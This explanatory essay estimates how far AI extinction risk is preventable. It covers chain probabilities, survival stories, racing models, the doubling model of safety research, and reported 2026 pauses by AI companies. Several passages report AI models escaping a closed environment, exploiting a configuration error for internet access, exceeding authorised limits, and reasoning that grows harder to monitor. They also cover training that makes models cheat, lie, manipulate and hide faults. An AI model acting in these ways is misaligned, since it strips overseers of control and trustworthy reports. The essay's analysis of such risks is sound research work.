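For this estimate, an extinction from AI counts as preventable if some added effort that people could actually make would stop it. That depends on whether any measure would work, whether people could carry it out, and whether they would. For example, a worldwide halt to advanced AI development might work if every country observed it, and governments might be able to enforce it by controlling the supply of specialised chips. But they might never agree to it, because each hopes to gain from the technology.

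Hanania gives a 40% chance that nothing would prevent extinction from AI, and a 40% chance that politics would block a solution if one exists. That leaves a 36% chance that a solution exists and politics doesn't block it. His estimate for politics combines cases where governments can't agree, because none can check whether the others are cheating, with cases where they could agree but choose not to.

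An extinction is unpreventable only if people are unable to prevent it, not if they are merely unwilling. Similarly, a smoker's cancer was preventable if they could have quit, even if they never tried. If, for illustration, half of the political failures in Hanania's estimate come from unwillingness, those cases count as preventable. The chance that a workable solution is within reach is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and his joint estimate rises from 4.3% to 5.8%.

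Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in a footnote to "AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They object to a single p(doom) because it doesn't show whether a pessimist thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or can but won't. They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. They warn that if most pessimists mean "won't" and everyone else hears "can't", people may give up and allow a disaster they could have stopped.

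Whether people *would* act also overlaps with the first factor. If the baseline risk already accounts for the efforts people are likely to make, deducting again for political failure counts that failure twice. But Hanania's 12% seems to be the risk if people make no special effort, and in that case the deduction is not double counting.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system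 that had such a reason.

They define destruction as extinction, the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, or a drastic and lasting fall in population. They look a few thousand years ahead, so their standard for survival is much more demanding than avoiding extinction by 2100.

The long horizon especially weakens the hope that scientific barriers will keep AI from becoming dangerous. Some researchers doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan, or expect developers to run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles matter more over decades than over millennia. AI about as capable as a person could help design its successors. Even without superhuman intelligence, millions of human-level systems could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.

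A ban would require governments to agree that AI threatens everyone, give up its benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. A developer who keeps building AI could collect vast rewards while everyone shares the risk, and AI becomes harder to give up as people come to depend on it. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban, and cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But small accidents persuade few people, even though they are more likely than large ones. AI would also have to be the clear cause, through a fault that engineers couldn't easily correct. Even a huge death toll may not be enough, since cars kill more than a million people a year and governments still allow them.

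An AI's goals could be harmless without being admirable. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, for example, might leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, and most goals require resources that people also need. An AI may also resist human control. Cappelen and colleagues add that indifference wouldn't last, because if one AI peacefully left for outer space, its makers would try to build another that stayed and did useful work.

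Oversight depends on fallible people and devices, such as an operator who must notice an attack and a shutdown switch that must work. Even a small risk accumulates, so a 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each year adds up to 2% over twenty years and 95% over three thousand. And as long as AI stays safe, developers have a reason to make it more powerful, which may make the old safeguards inadequate. These strong objections to relying on oversight for millennia are much weaker when applied to the rest of this century.

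Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several imaginary people rather than settling on one set of probabilities. Each person estimates the chance that a way of surviving works if the ones above it in the table have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Hopeful about alignment | Hopeful about a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
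| A ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Harmless goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

They reject the strong optimist's view and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose someone gives barriers and bans together an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must give harmless goals or oversight at least a 75% chance of working in the other 20% of cases.

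This shows how confident an optimist has to be, but the model allows estimates below 5%. Someone who gives scientific barriers 90% and the other three 50% each gets 1.25%. That much confidence in scientific barriers would be hard to defend over thousands of years, though less so over a few decades. The 5% also includes disasters that people survive, so the probability of extinction alone could be lower.

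Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), notes that Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save it, whereas people usually assume that humanity will survive and ask how AI might change that. This approach puts pressure on optimists to say what they are counting on, but it makes the risk look too high if it leaves out a way humanity could survive.

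The philosopher Leonard Dung raises that objection. He suggests a fifth possibility, in which many superhuman systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people have plenty of experience with friends missing parties but none with a species surviving superhuman AI.

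### Which of these would be prevention

Prevention includes a ban, oversight, and harmless goals that researchers give AI through alignment work. A scientific barrier, or harmless goals that arose by luck from ordinary commercial training, would save humanity even if nobody had ever worried about AI, so neither counts as prevention.

Two people can therefore agree on the risk and disagree widely about how much prevention can do. Suppose the first gives scientific barriers a 90% chance and each of the other three ways of surviving 20%, while the second gives barriers 10% and each of the others 62%. Both put the risk at about 5%. But if everything except the barriers depends on deliberate effort, the risk without that effort would be 10% for the first and 90% for the second. So the first thinks effort removes about half of the risk, and the second thinks it removes nearly 95%.

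Those shares compare all prevention with none, whereas the second factor covers only what further effort would add. The moderate optimist in the table faces a risk of 6.25%. If extra work raised the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 60%, the risk would fall to 5%, and the work would have prevented a fifth of the remaining catastrophes. If it also raised the chances of a ban and of harmless goals to 60%, the risk would fall to 3.2%, and the work would have prevented almost half. A person could believe that people are very good at averting danger and still think that further effort would prevent only a minority of the catastrophes that would otherwise still happen.

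Improving one safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have stopped the research in time. In the earlier table of outcomes with and without added effort, this case would be one where the effort causes the extinction.

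The authors recommend preparing to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban. A near miss would be the best opportunity, if it frightened people as much as a disaster would. The authors don't conclude that people should cause accidents, or that safety researchers should stop preventing them.

### Dangerous worlds are usually the harder ones to save

A 60% chance of prevention, based on the belief that people usually solve their problems, is probably too high for this factor, which covers only the cases where AI is on course to kill everyone. The earlier example of easy and hard alignment showed why. Political cooperation has the same effect. If rival companies and governments can't cooperate, extinction is more likely on the expected course, and an added effort to prevent it is less likely to succeed.

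The next example combines the two. All the numbers in the first, second and fourth columns are invented.

| Kind of world | Chance of this world | Risk of extinction on the expected course | Share of all extinctions | Chance that added effort would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy, cooperation strong | 35% | 1% | 3.5% | 80% |
| Alignment easy, cooperation weak | 35% | 4% | 14% | 60% |
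| Alignment hard, cooperation strong | 15% | 15% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Alignment hard, cooperation weak | 15% | 40% | 60% | 25% |

The overall risk of extinction is 10%. Added effort has a 60% chance of being enough to prevent it, averaged over all four kinds of world. But six in ten extinctions happen in worlds where alignment is hard and cooperation is weak, which make up fewer than one in six of all worlds. Where extinction would otherwise happen, added effort has only a 37% chance of preventing it. The joint estimate is therefore 3.7%, not the 6% from multiplying the two overall figures.

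The opposing argument is that visible danger makes people act. Bentham's Bulldog assumes this in thinking that a near miss would probably lead to a shutdown. Governments that now refuse to cooperate may change their minds, and companies may spend far more on safety.

Most of that response, however, should be counted in the first factor, because if people will react to warnings, the expected course is already safer. If warnings lower the risk of extinction in the last row of the table from 40% to 25%, the overall risk falls from 10% to 7.75%. The chance that added effort would prevent a remaining extinction rises slightly, from 37% to 41%, because fewer of the extinctions come from the hardest worlds. The joint estimate still falls, from 3.7% to 3.2%, because there is less risk left to remove.

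Humanity could also go extinct in a world where alignment is easy. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* points out that people sometimes fail to solve even easy problems on the first try. If humanity died because a company skipped a well-known precaution, a modest added effort might have prevented it. In the example, 17.5% of extinctions happen where alignment is easy. If careless failures are more common than that, extinction is more likely to be preventable.

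Hanania's combined 36% is therefore easier to defend than a single 60%, although he reached it by allowing for political failure, not by considering which worlds are dangerous. If his two 60% figures describe problems in general, each should be lower for the dangerous cases, which would make 36% too high as well.

### A halt, many partial measures, or neither

Yudkowsky and Soares expect present alignment methods to fail on superhuman AI, and argue that only a worldwide halt to its development would prevent extinction. They think humanity could likely prevent extinction if it chose to, but are pessimistic about whether it will. On their view, prevention depends almost entirely on politics, and research that doesn't lead to a halt does little to reduce the danger.

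The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and recommends many measures that each help a little, including technical research, regulation and ways to slow AI's self-improvement. If ten measures each removed 5% of the risk left by the others, together they would remove about 40% of the original risk.

The two sides disagree about whether such measures would fail together. Monitoring, testing and a shutdown switch all help against an AI that makes clumsy mistakes. A system much more capable than its overseers might defeat all of them for the same reason, and ten partial measures would then give little more protection than one. MacAskill's approach is more promising if dangerous abilities arrive gradually, because people can then repair each safeguard before they face a more capable system. It is also compatible with a halt, since measures that slow development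 could allow time to negotiate one.

Others think competition makes prevention hopeless, because any company or country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose two governments each value winning the race at 100, a tie at 60, and losing at 20. They tie if both race or both hold back. If either races, there is some chance that everyone dies, which both value at zero.

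In this model, a government always does better by racing if its rival races. If its rival holds back, holding back is worth 60, and racing is worth 100 multiplied by the chance of survival. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance of extinction is below 40%. At 10%, racing is worth 90, so each government races whatever the other does. At 50%, racing is worth only 50, so two governments that trusted each other would both hold back.

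Whether governments race depends on the risk they believe in. If leaders think the chance of extinction is a few per cent, they will race even if the true chance is far higher. This is another reason the dangerous cases are hard to save, because in many of them leaders won't have recognised the danger. But competition doesn't make prevention hopeless, even when leaders think the risk is low. An agreement between governments that believed in a 10% risk would hold if they could reliably detect cheating and the penalty for it was worth more than 30 on the same scale. Cappelen and colleagues mention proposals to monitor the specialised chips needed to train large models, which could help with detection.

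### What companies and governments did in 2026

There was some evidence in 2026 that competitors can slow down. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI cited another concern, early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

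On 12 September, following the July statement by AI companies' employees, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters also relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

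These decisions count against the claim that no company will ever slow down while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long halt, because OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days by ANI's count (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Cappelen and colleagues give two conditions for an accident that could lead to a ban. The incidents met one, because AI had clearly caused them, but not the other, because OpenAI could treat them as security faults to repair.

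Anthropic's delay in November is more encouraging in one respect, because it didn't follow an accident. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His remark suggests that a company can't wait long without an agreement that binds its competitors.

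He now wants Congress to provide one. His proposals of 30 November include mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, and government power to halt development of models that are too dangerous. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

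All of this falls short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei as still describing stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

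So far the main national agreement is the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. It is voluntary and mostly concerns safety audits, and Trump has encouraged companies to regulate themselves. The Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that passing one will be difficult, partly because Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

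Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over job losses from rapid automation might lead to a ban on making AI more capable. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and unemployed workers in the United States have little influence on policy in China. Rapid automation would also make the economy more dependent on AI, so a ban would become more costly as public support for it grew.

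The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. In September they agreed to exchange views on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks were also meant to cover good practice in testing advanced models and ways to keep human judgement in control. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

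The same visit showed that the two governments are far from a shared limit on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged them to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the military understanding would not affect competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions the same week.

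An incident channel could still help, since a serious accident is more likely to change both governments' minds if both learn of it quickly and believe the account. But it wouldn't reveal whether either government was secretly training a more powerful system. An enforceable halt would need inspections or chip monitoring to detect such training, and the terms announced in September provide for neither.

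## How much progress twenty years could bring

The third factor in the estimate is the chance that work in the next twenty years makes real progress, given that AI is on course to cause extinction and that some added effort could prevent it. Part of that work is political, such as setting up the inspections a halt would need. The rest is mostly research into making advanced AI safe, and it is easy to assume that such research has reduced the danger when it has only added to knowledge.

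### Knowing more and being safer

Suppose a laboratory develops a reliable test for whether an AI system is deceiving its overseers. This would advance knowledge, but it would reduce the risk of extinction only if companies used the test and acted on bad results before anyone built a system that could kill everyone.

Research can also lower the risk without solving alignment. If somebody proved that every known alignment method fails above a certain level of AI ability, many people would raise their p(doom). But the proof might persuade governments to stop AI development below that level, and extinction would then be less likely than if nobody had found it. So a rise or fall in people's estimates doesn't show whether safety work is succeeding.

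Progress could count as meaningful if the work cuts the baseline risk by at least a tenth before the first systems capable of causing extinction arrive. A cut of a tenth would lower a 10% risk to 9%, or a 1% risk to 0.9%. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but a fraction lets people who disagree about the size of the risk apply the same test. A threshold of one percentage point would not work for a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38%, because the risk could not fall that far.

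### The doubling model

People who put numbers on safety work usually assume diminishing returns, so that an extra year of research achieves less when a great deal of research already exists. In the standard model, each doubling of the total effort ever spent on safety removes the same fraction, *r*, of the risk that remains. If the risk is *p* at today's total, then after *n* doublings it is

*p* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

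Each row of the table starts from a risk of 10%. If *r* is 5%, three successive doublings reduce the risk to 9.5%, 9.0% and then 8.6%. If *r* is 10%, three doublings reduce it to 7.3%.

| Cut per doubling (*r*) | Risk after one doubling | Risk after three doublings | Total effort needed to cut the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 9.7% | about 1,400 times today's |
| 5% | 9.5% | 8.6% | about 4 times today's |
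| 10% | 9.0% | 7.3% | twice today's |
| 20% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 1.4 times today's |

A reasonable guess is that the total work done on AI safety will double three times in twenty years, reaching eight times today's amount. By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked in the field in 2025, and its technical part was growing by 21% a year. If the whole field has always grown at that pace, the work done so far equals about five years of work at its present size. Another twenty years without growth would multiply the total almost fivefold, which is slightly more than two doublings. If the field kept growing at 21% a year, the total would double about five and a half times, but the field would need 45 times as many people by the end.

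Some of this growth will happen whatever anyone decides today, and the baseline risk already accounts for it. If people expect three doublings anyway, the baseline in the example is 8.6% rather than 10%. To produce a fourth doubling, an added effort would have to do as much work as the field had done in its whole history up to then, and this would lower the risk by less than half a point, to 8.1%.

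The model estimates the fall in risk directly, so it replaces both the second and third factors. Multiplying its result by the chance that extinction is preventable would count the same doubt twice. The model can also be used to check how ambitious the other estimates are. Hanania thinks people could prevent 36% of the danger. If each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 5%, removing 36% would take almost nine doublings, or about 400 times the effort so far. At 10% per doubling, it would take about 19 times the effort so far. However, Hanania was estimating whether people can solve the problem, not how much progress they will make by a given date.

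### Where the 5% comes from

The reasoning behind the model comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources they spend. Going from 100 researchers to 200 would then help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Suppose the effort needed to make AI safe is somewhere between today's total and a million times as much, and each doubling is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, so each has a 5% chance. If the range covered only a factor of a thousand, there would be about ten doublings, each with a 10% chance. In the 5% example, each doubling removes 5% of the original risk, while in the standard model it removes 5% of the remaining risk. Over three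 doublings this makes little difference, with a total reduction of 15% in the example and 14% in the standard model.

The example assumes that some amount of effort within the range would succeed. With Hanania's 40% chance that nothing would help, the 5% falls to 3%. Cotton-Barratt also warns that his models' conclusions depend heavily on the logarithm and could change substantially with different returns to effort.

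In 2015 he and a co-author turned the method into an online calculator for the Global Priorities Project. Users entered the risk from advanced AI given all the safety work people would do, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert, and the community's eventual size. He and his co-author expected the answer to be within a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the truth. One user replied that the calculator had replaced one confusing question with two.

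Later versions count the total effort over time instead of the final number of people. In 2022, a commenter on a similar calculation suggested this and considered the hypothetical case in which each doubling removed 5–10% of the risk. That comment is the cited source for the default of 5% in a 2026 career calculator. The calculator's creator says that nobody has measured this number, and that it largely determines whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points. The creator later admitted using the wrong figure for the risk itself and warned that other inputs were probably wrong too.

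So the 5% rests on an argument from ignorance and a commenter's hypothetical, not on data. It is hard to see how anyone could measure *r*, because nobody can rerun history with twice as much safety research and see whether humanity survives. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, describes a project to estimate other inputs to such a model. One method was to look at how well people in the past predicted which measures would help with a coming challenge. That could show how much less useful work is when done early, but not how much doubling the research would achieve.

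The value of *r* may also change. Some research has to happen in sequence, so twice as many people can't always finish it in half the time. A group might achieve nothing until it is large enough to tackle the whole problem, and then make rapid progress. Cotton-Barratt expects that when dangerous systems are close, people will know better which work will be useful, which would make *r* larger then. But the people who choose a field's basic methods early on may influence all later work.

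### Work that achieves nothing or does harm

Even if the average cut is 5%, many projects may fail. Rethink Priorities, an organisation that compares ways of doing good, built a model that simulates a project many times and randomly determines each time whether it helps, does nothing or backfires. One set of default values for a very large AI safety project gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, so the project had about a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. A critic thought that a project assumed to cost more than eight billion dollars should have better odds.

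A whole field could still be useful at such odds. If a hundred projects succeeded or failed independently, there would be an 85% chance that at least one helped. But there would also be a 56% chance that at least one made things worse, and perhaps nobody would know which one.

The doubling model can include the possibility that safety work is harmful. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the work is beneficial and each doubling cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and each doubling raises the risk by 10%. After three doublings, a starting risk of 10% falls to an average of 7.9%, compared with 7.3% if harm were impossible. Three doublings would lower the risk on average unless the chance that the work is harmful were about 45% or higher. People who think safety research has mostly helped companies sell AI might accept a figure that high, but people with only modest worries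 about side effects would still have reason to support the work.

The worry has a plausible mechanism. Brendan Halstead forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, which estimates how much AI speeds up programmers. He thinks that faults in the systems' alignment and judgement have already reduced that speed-up and may become the main obstacle to fully automating programming. If he is right, researchers who repair those faults will also bring more powerful systems closer, leaving less time for the rest of the work.

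### What today's results can show

Technical results from 2026 are mixed. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. In September, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

Automated researchers matter to the doubling model because companies could copy them far faster than universities can train people. If they brought ten doublings in a few years, a 10% risk would fall to 6%, even if each doubling cut the remaining risk by only 5%. But the same systems can also help make AI more capable, which would bring the danger forward. *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* offers another calculator, which treats progress in AI and progress in safety as independent, an assumption its creator concedes is vastly inaccurate. The gain depends on how early people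 put automated researchers to work on safety, and how many they use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that the model is planning to cheat. The result from OpenAI matters because, if that text becomes less informative, overseers lose one of their few direct ways of checking a system just as it becomes able to do more damage.

*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures that Paul Christiano gave in November. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. So if a fault stops appearing in tests, it may be gone, or the model may have become better at hiding it. Christiano thinks nobody can yet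 count on any of the available fixes.

He now puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, about the same as he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid one. So in his judgement, the past three years of research have not made the careless route much safer. That is hard to reconcile with very rapid progress, though it doesn't measure *r*, which concerns the risk on the course people will actually take.

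Optimists can point out that most current AI systems behave well most of the time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how well future systems would treat people, and about how relevant it is that today's seem fairly nice. The good behaviour is evidence against the idea that training always produces hostile systems. It is weaker evidence about how a system that could take control would behave, because today's models have never had that opportunity.

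An alignment method's success on current AI systems should change people's minds only a little about whether it will work on far more capable ones, though a failure can be much more informative. Suppose there is an even chance that a method will keep working on far more capable AI. If it will, it has a 95% chance of passing a test on today's models. If it won't, it still has an 80% chance of passing, because today's models are easier to control. A pass then raises the chance that the method will keep working from 50% to only 54%, whereas a failure lowers it to 20%.

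Even a perfect record would leave room for doubt. A method that fails on 26% of faults will still repair ten in a row about one time in twenty. That figure also assumes that the next fault resembles the first ten, and nobody knows whether this holds for superhuman systems. Researchers could learn more by testing whether a method developed on weaker models still works on stronger ones. Repeated success across several generations of models would be better evidence than any number of repairs to a single model, but it would still come only from systems unable to overpower their overseers.

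### How long the window stays open

The example of three doublings assumed that people have the full twenty years. If dangerous systems arrive after only one doubling, a risk of 10% falls to 9.5%, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.4. The reduction therefore depends heavily on when these systems arrive, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group calculated that it would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept advancing at 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Halstead was more cautious, giving a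 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

All of the August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they understate the time available if companies or governments slow development. An automated coder also might not be able to kill everyone, though it could help to build a system that could.

In November the group shortened its forecasts again after a report by METR. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year at somewhat below half. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody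 slows down.

Others expect AI to take longer. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In July 2026, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

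The next table shows what these dates would mean for the risk if dangerous systems arrived with each milestone. It is based on a risk of 10% at today's total effort, a cut of 5% per doubling of that effort, and three evenly spaced doublings every twenty years from the start of 2027.

| Forecast | Date | Doublings by then | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | mid-2028 | 0.2 | 9.9% |
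| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | 0.9 | 9.6% |
| Full automation (Erdil) | 2040 | 2.0 | 9.0% |
| AGI (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 3.5 | 8.4% |

Human researchers working at this pace would barely reduce the risk before Kokotajlo's date. The model may overstate even this small reduction, because it counts all effort equally. According to *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. A programme to train new professors, for example, would do little good by 2028.

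Early arrival can still be worth working on even though it leaves a short window, because each extra year of work makes up a larger share of the total when fewer people ever get to work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses. Their median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that an extra unit of work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as many resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these guesses work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, despite being less likely to matter.

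That result assumed that work done now doesn't attract more people later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, and that a field which is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. Work on late arrival was then about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Both results depend heavily on the 0.22. If the two periods were now equally likely and the other 2015 guesses still held, work on early arrival would be 15 times as valuable as work on late arrival in the first model and three times as valuable in the second.

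If dangerous systems arrive only after 2046, the work of the next twenty years could still meet the threshold for meaningful progress, even if the benefit came in 2060. Its findings would remain available, and the students trained in that time would become the next generation of researchers. But it would make up a smaller share of all the work eventually done. If the total doubled three more times after 2046, the work done by then would be an eighth of it.

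These dates allow a rough estimate of the third factor. If each doubling cuts the risk by 5%, cutting it by a tenth takes slightly more than two doublings, which the field would reach around 2040 at the pace in the table. The chance of meaningful progress is then about the chance that dangerous systems arrive after 2040. Someone who shared Erdil's median and expected the danger to come with full automation would put that chance at about 50%. The cutoff would be about 2033 at 10% per doubling and the late 2090s at 1%.

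But the chain rule requires the chance of progress given that AI is on course to cause extinction, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely after rapid AI progress as after slow AI progress. Suppose arrival is equally likely before and after 2040, and the baseline risk is 16% if it is early and 4% if it is late. The overall risk is then 10%, but four out of five extinctions follow an early arrival, so the chance of meaningful progress, given that extinction is coming, is 20% rather than 50%.

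Preventability has the opposite effect, because extra time makes a solution easier to carry out. If added effort would be enough to prevent extinction in 30% of the early cases and 60% of the late ones, it would be enough in 36% of all extinction cases. A third of those preventable cases follow a late arrival, so the third factor rises from 20% to about 33%. The joint estimate is then 0.10 × 0.36 × 0.33, or 1.2%. Using the 50% as the third factor would give 1.8%.

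## How far a small joint probability can be trusted

Hanania's 4% is a degree of belief, so nobody can check it by counting cases, as an engineer can check a failure rate by counting faulty parts. Even the outcome will hardly show whether it was a good estimate. Suppose one person gives AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and another gives it 10%. The first person then gives survival a probability of 99.9% and the second gives it 90%, so survival would favour the first estimate by a factor of only 1.11, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the two.

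### The case against using these numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they accept extinction forecasts as an academic activity and as a possible help to companies. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom has to justify itself to those who disagree. If it stops companies from releasing their models openly because of a 10% risk, it must be able to explain that figure.

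Most estimates of risk come from past cases. A car insurer can choose among several sets of past accidents, and the resulting estimates might differ by 20%, which is close enough for setting premiums. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The estimates from Freitas-Groff's reference classes differ enormously, which supports this objection.

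A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The course of AI depends on inventions and governments, for which nobody has equations. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, they can't infer from this whether people would stay in control.

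Without cases or a theory, forecasters rely on their own judgement, which differs widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The middle half of the superforecasters put it between nearly zero and 1%. An expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile therefore differed by at least a factor of 100, after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

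Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scores can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, so a good record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of one. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

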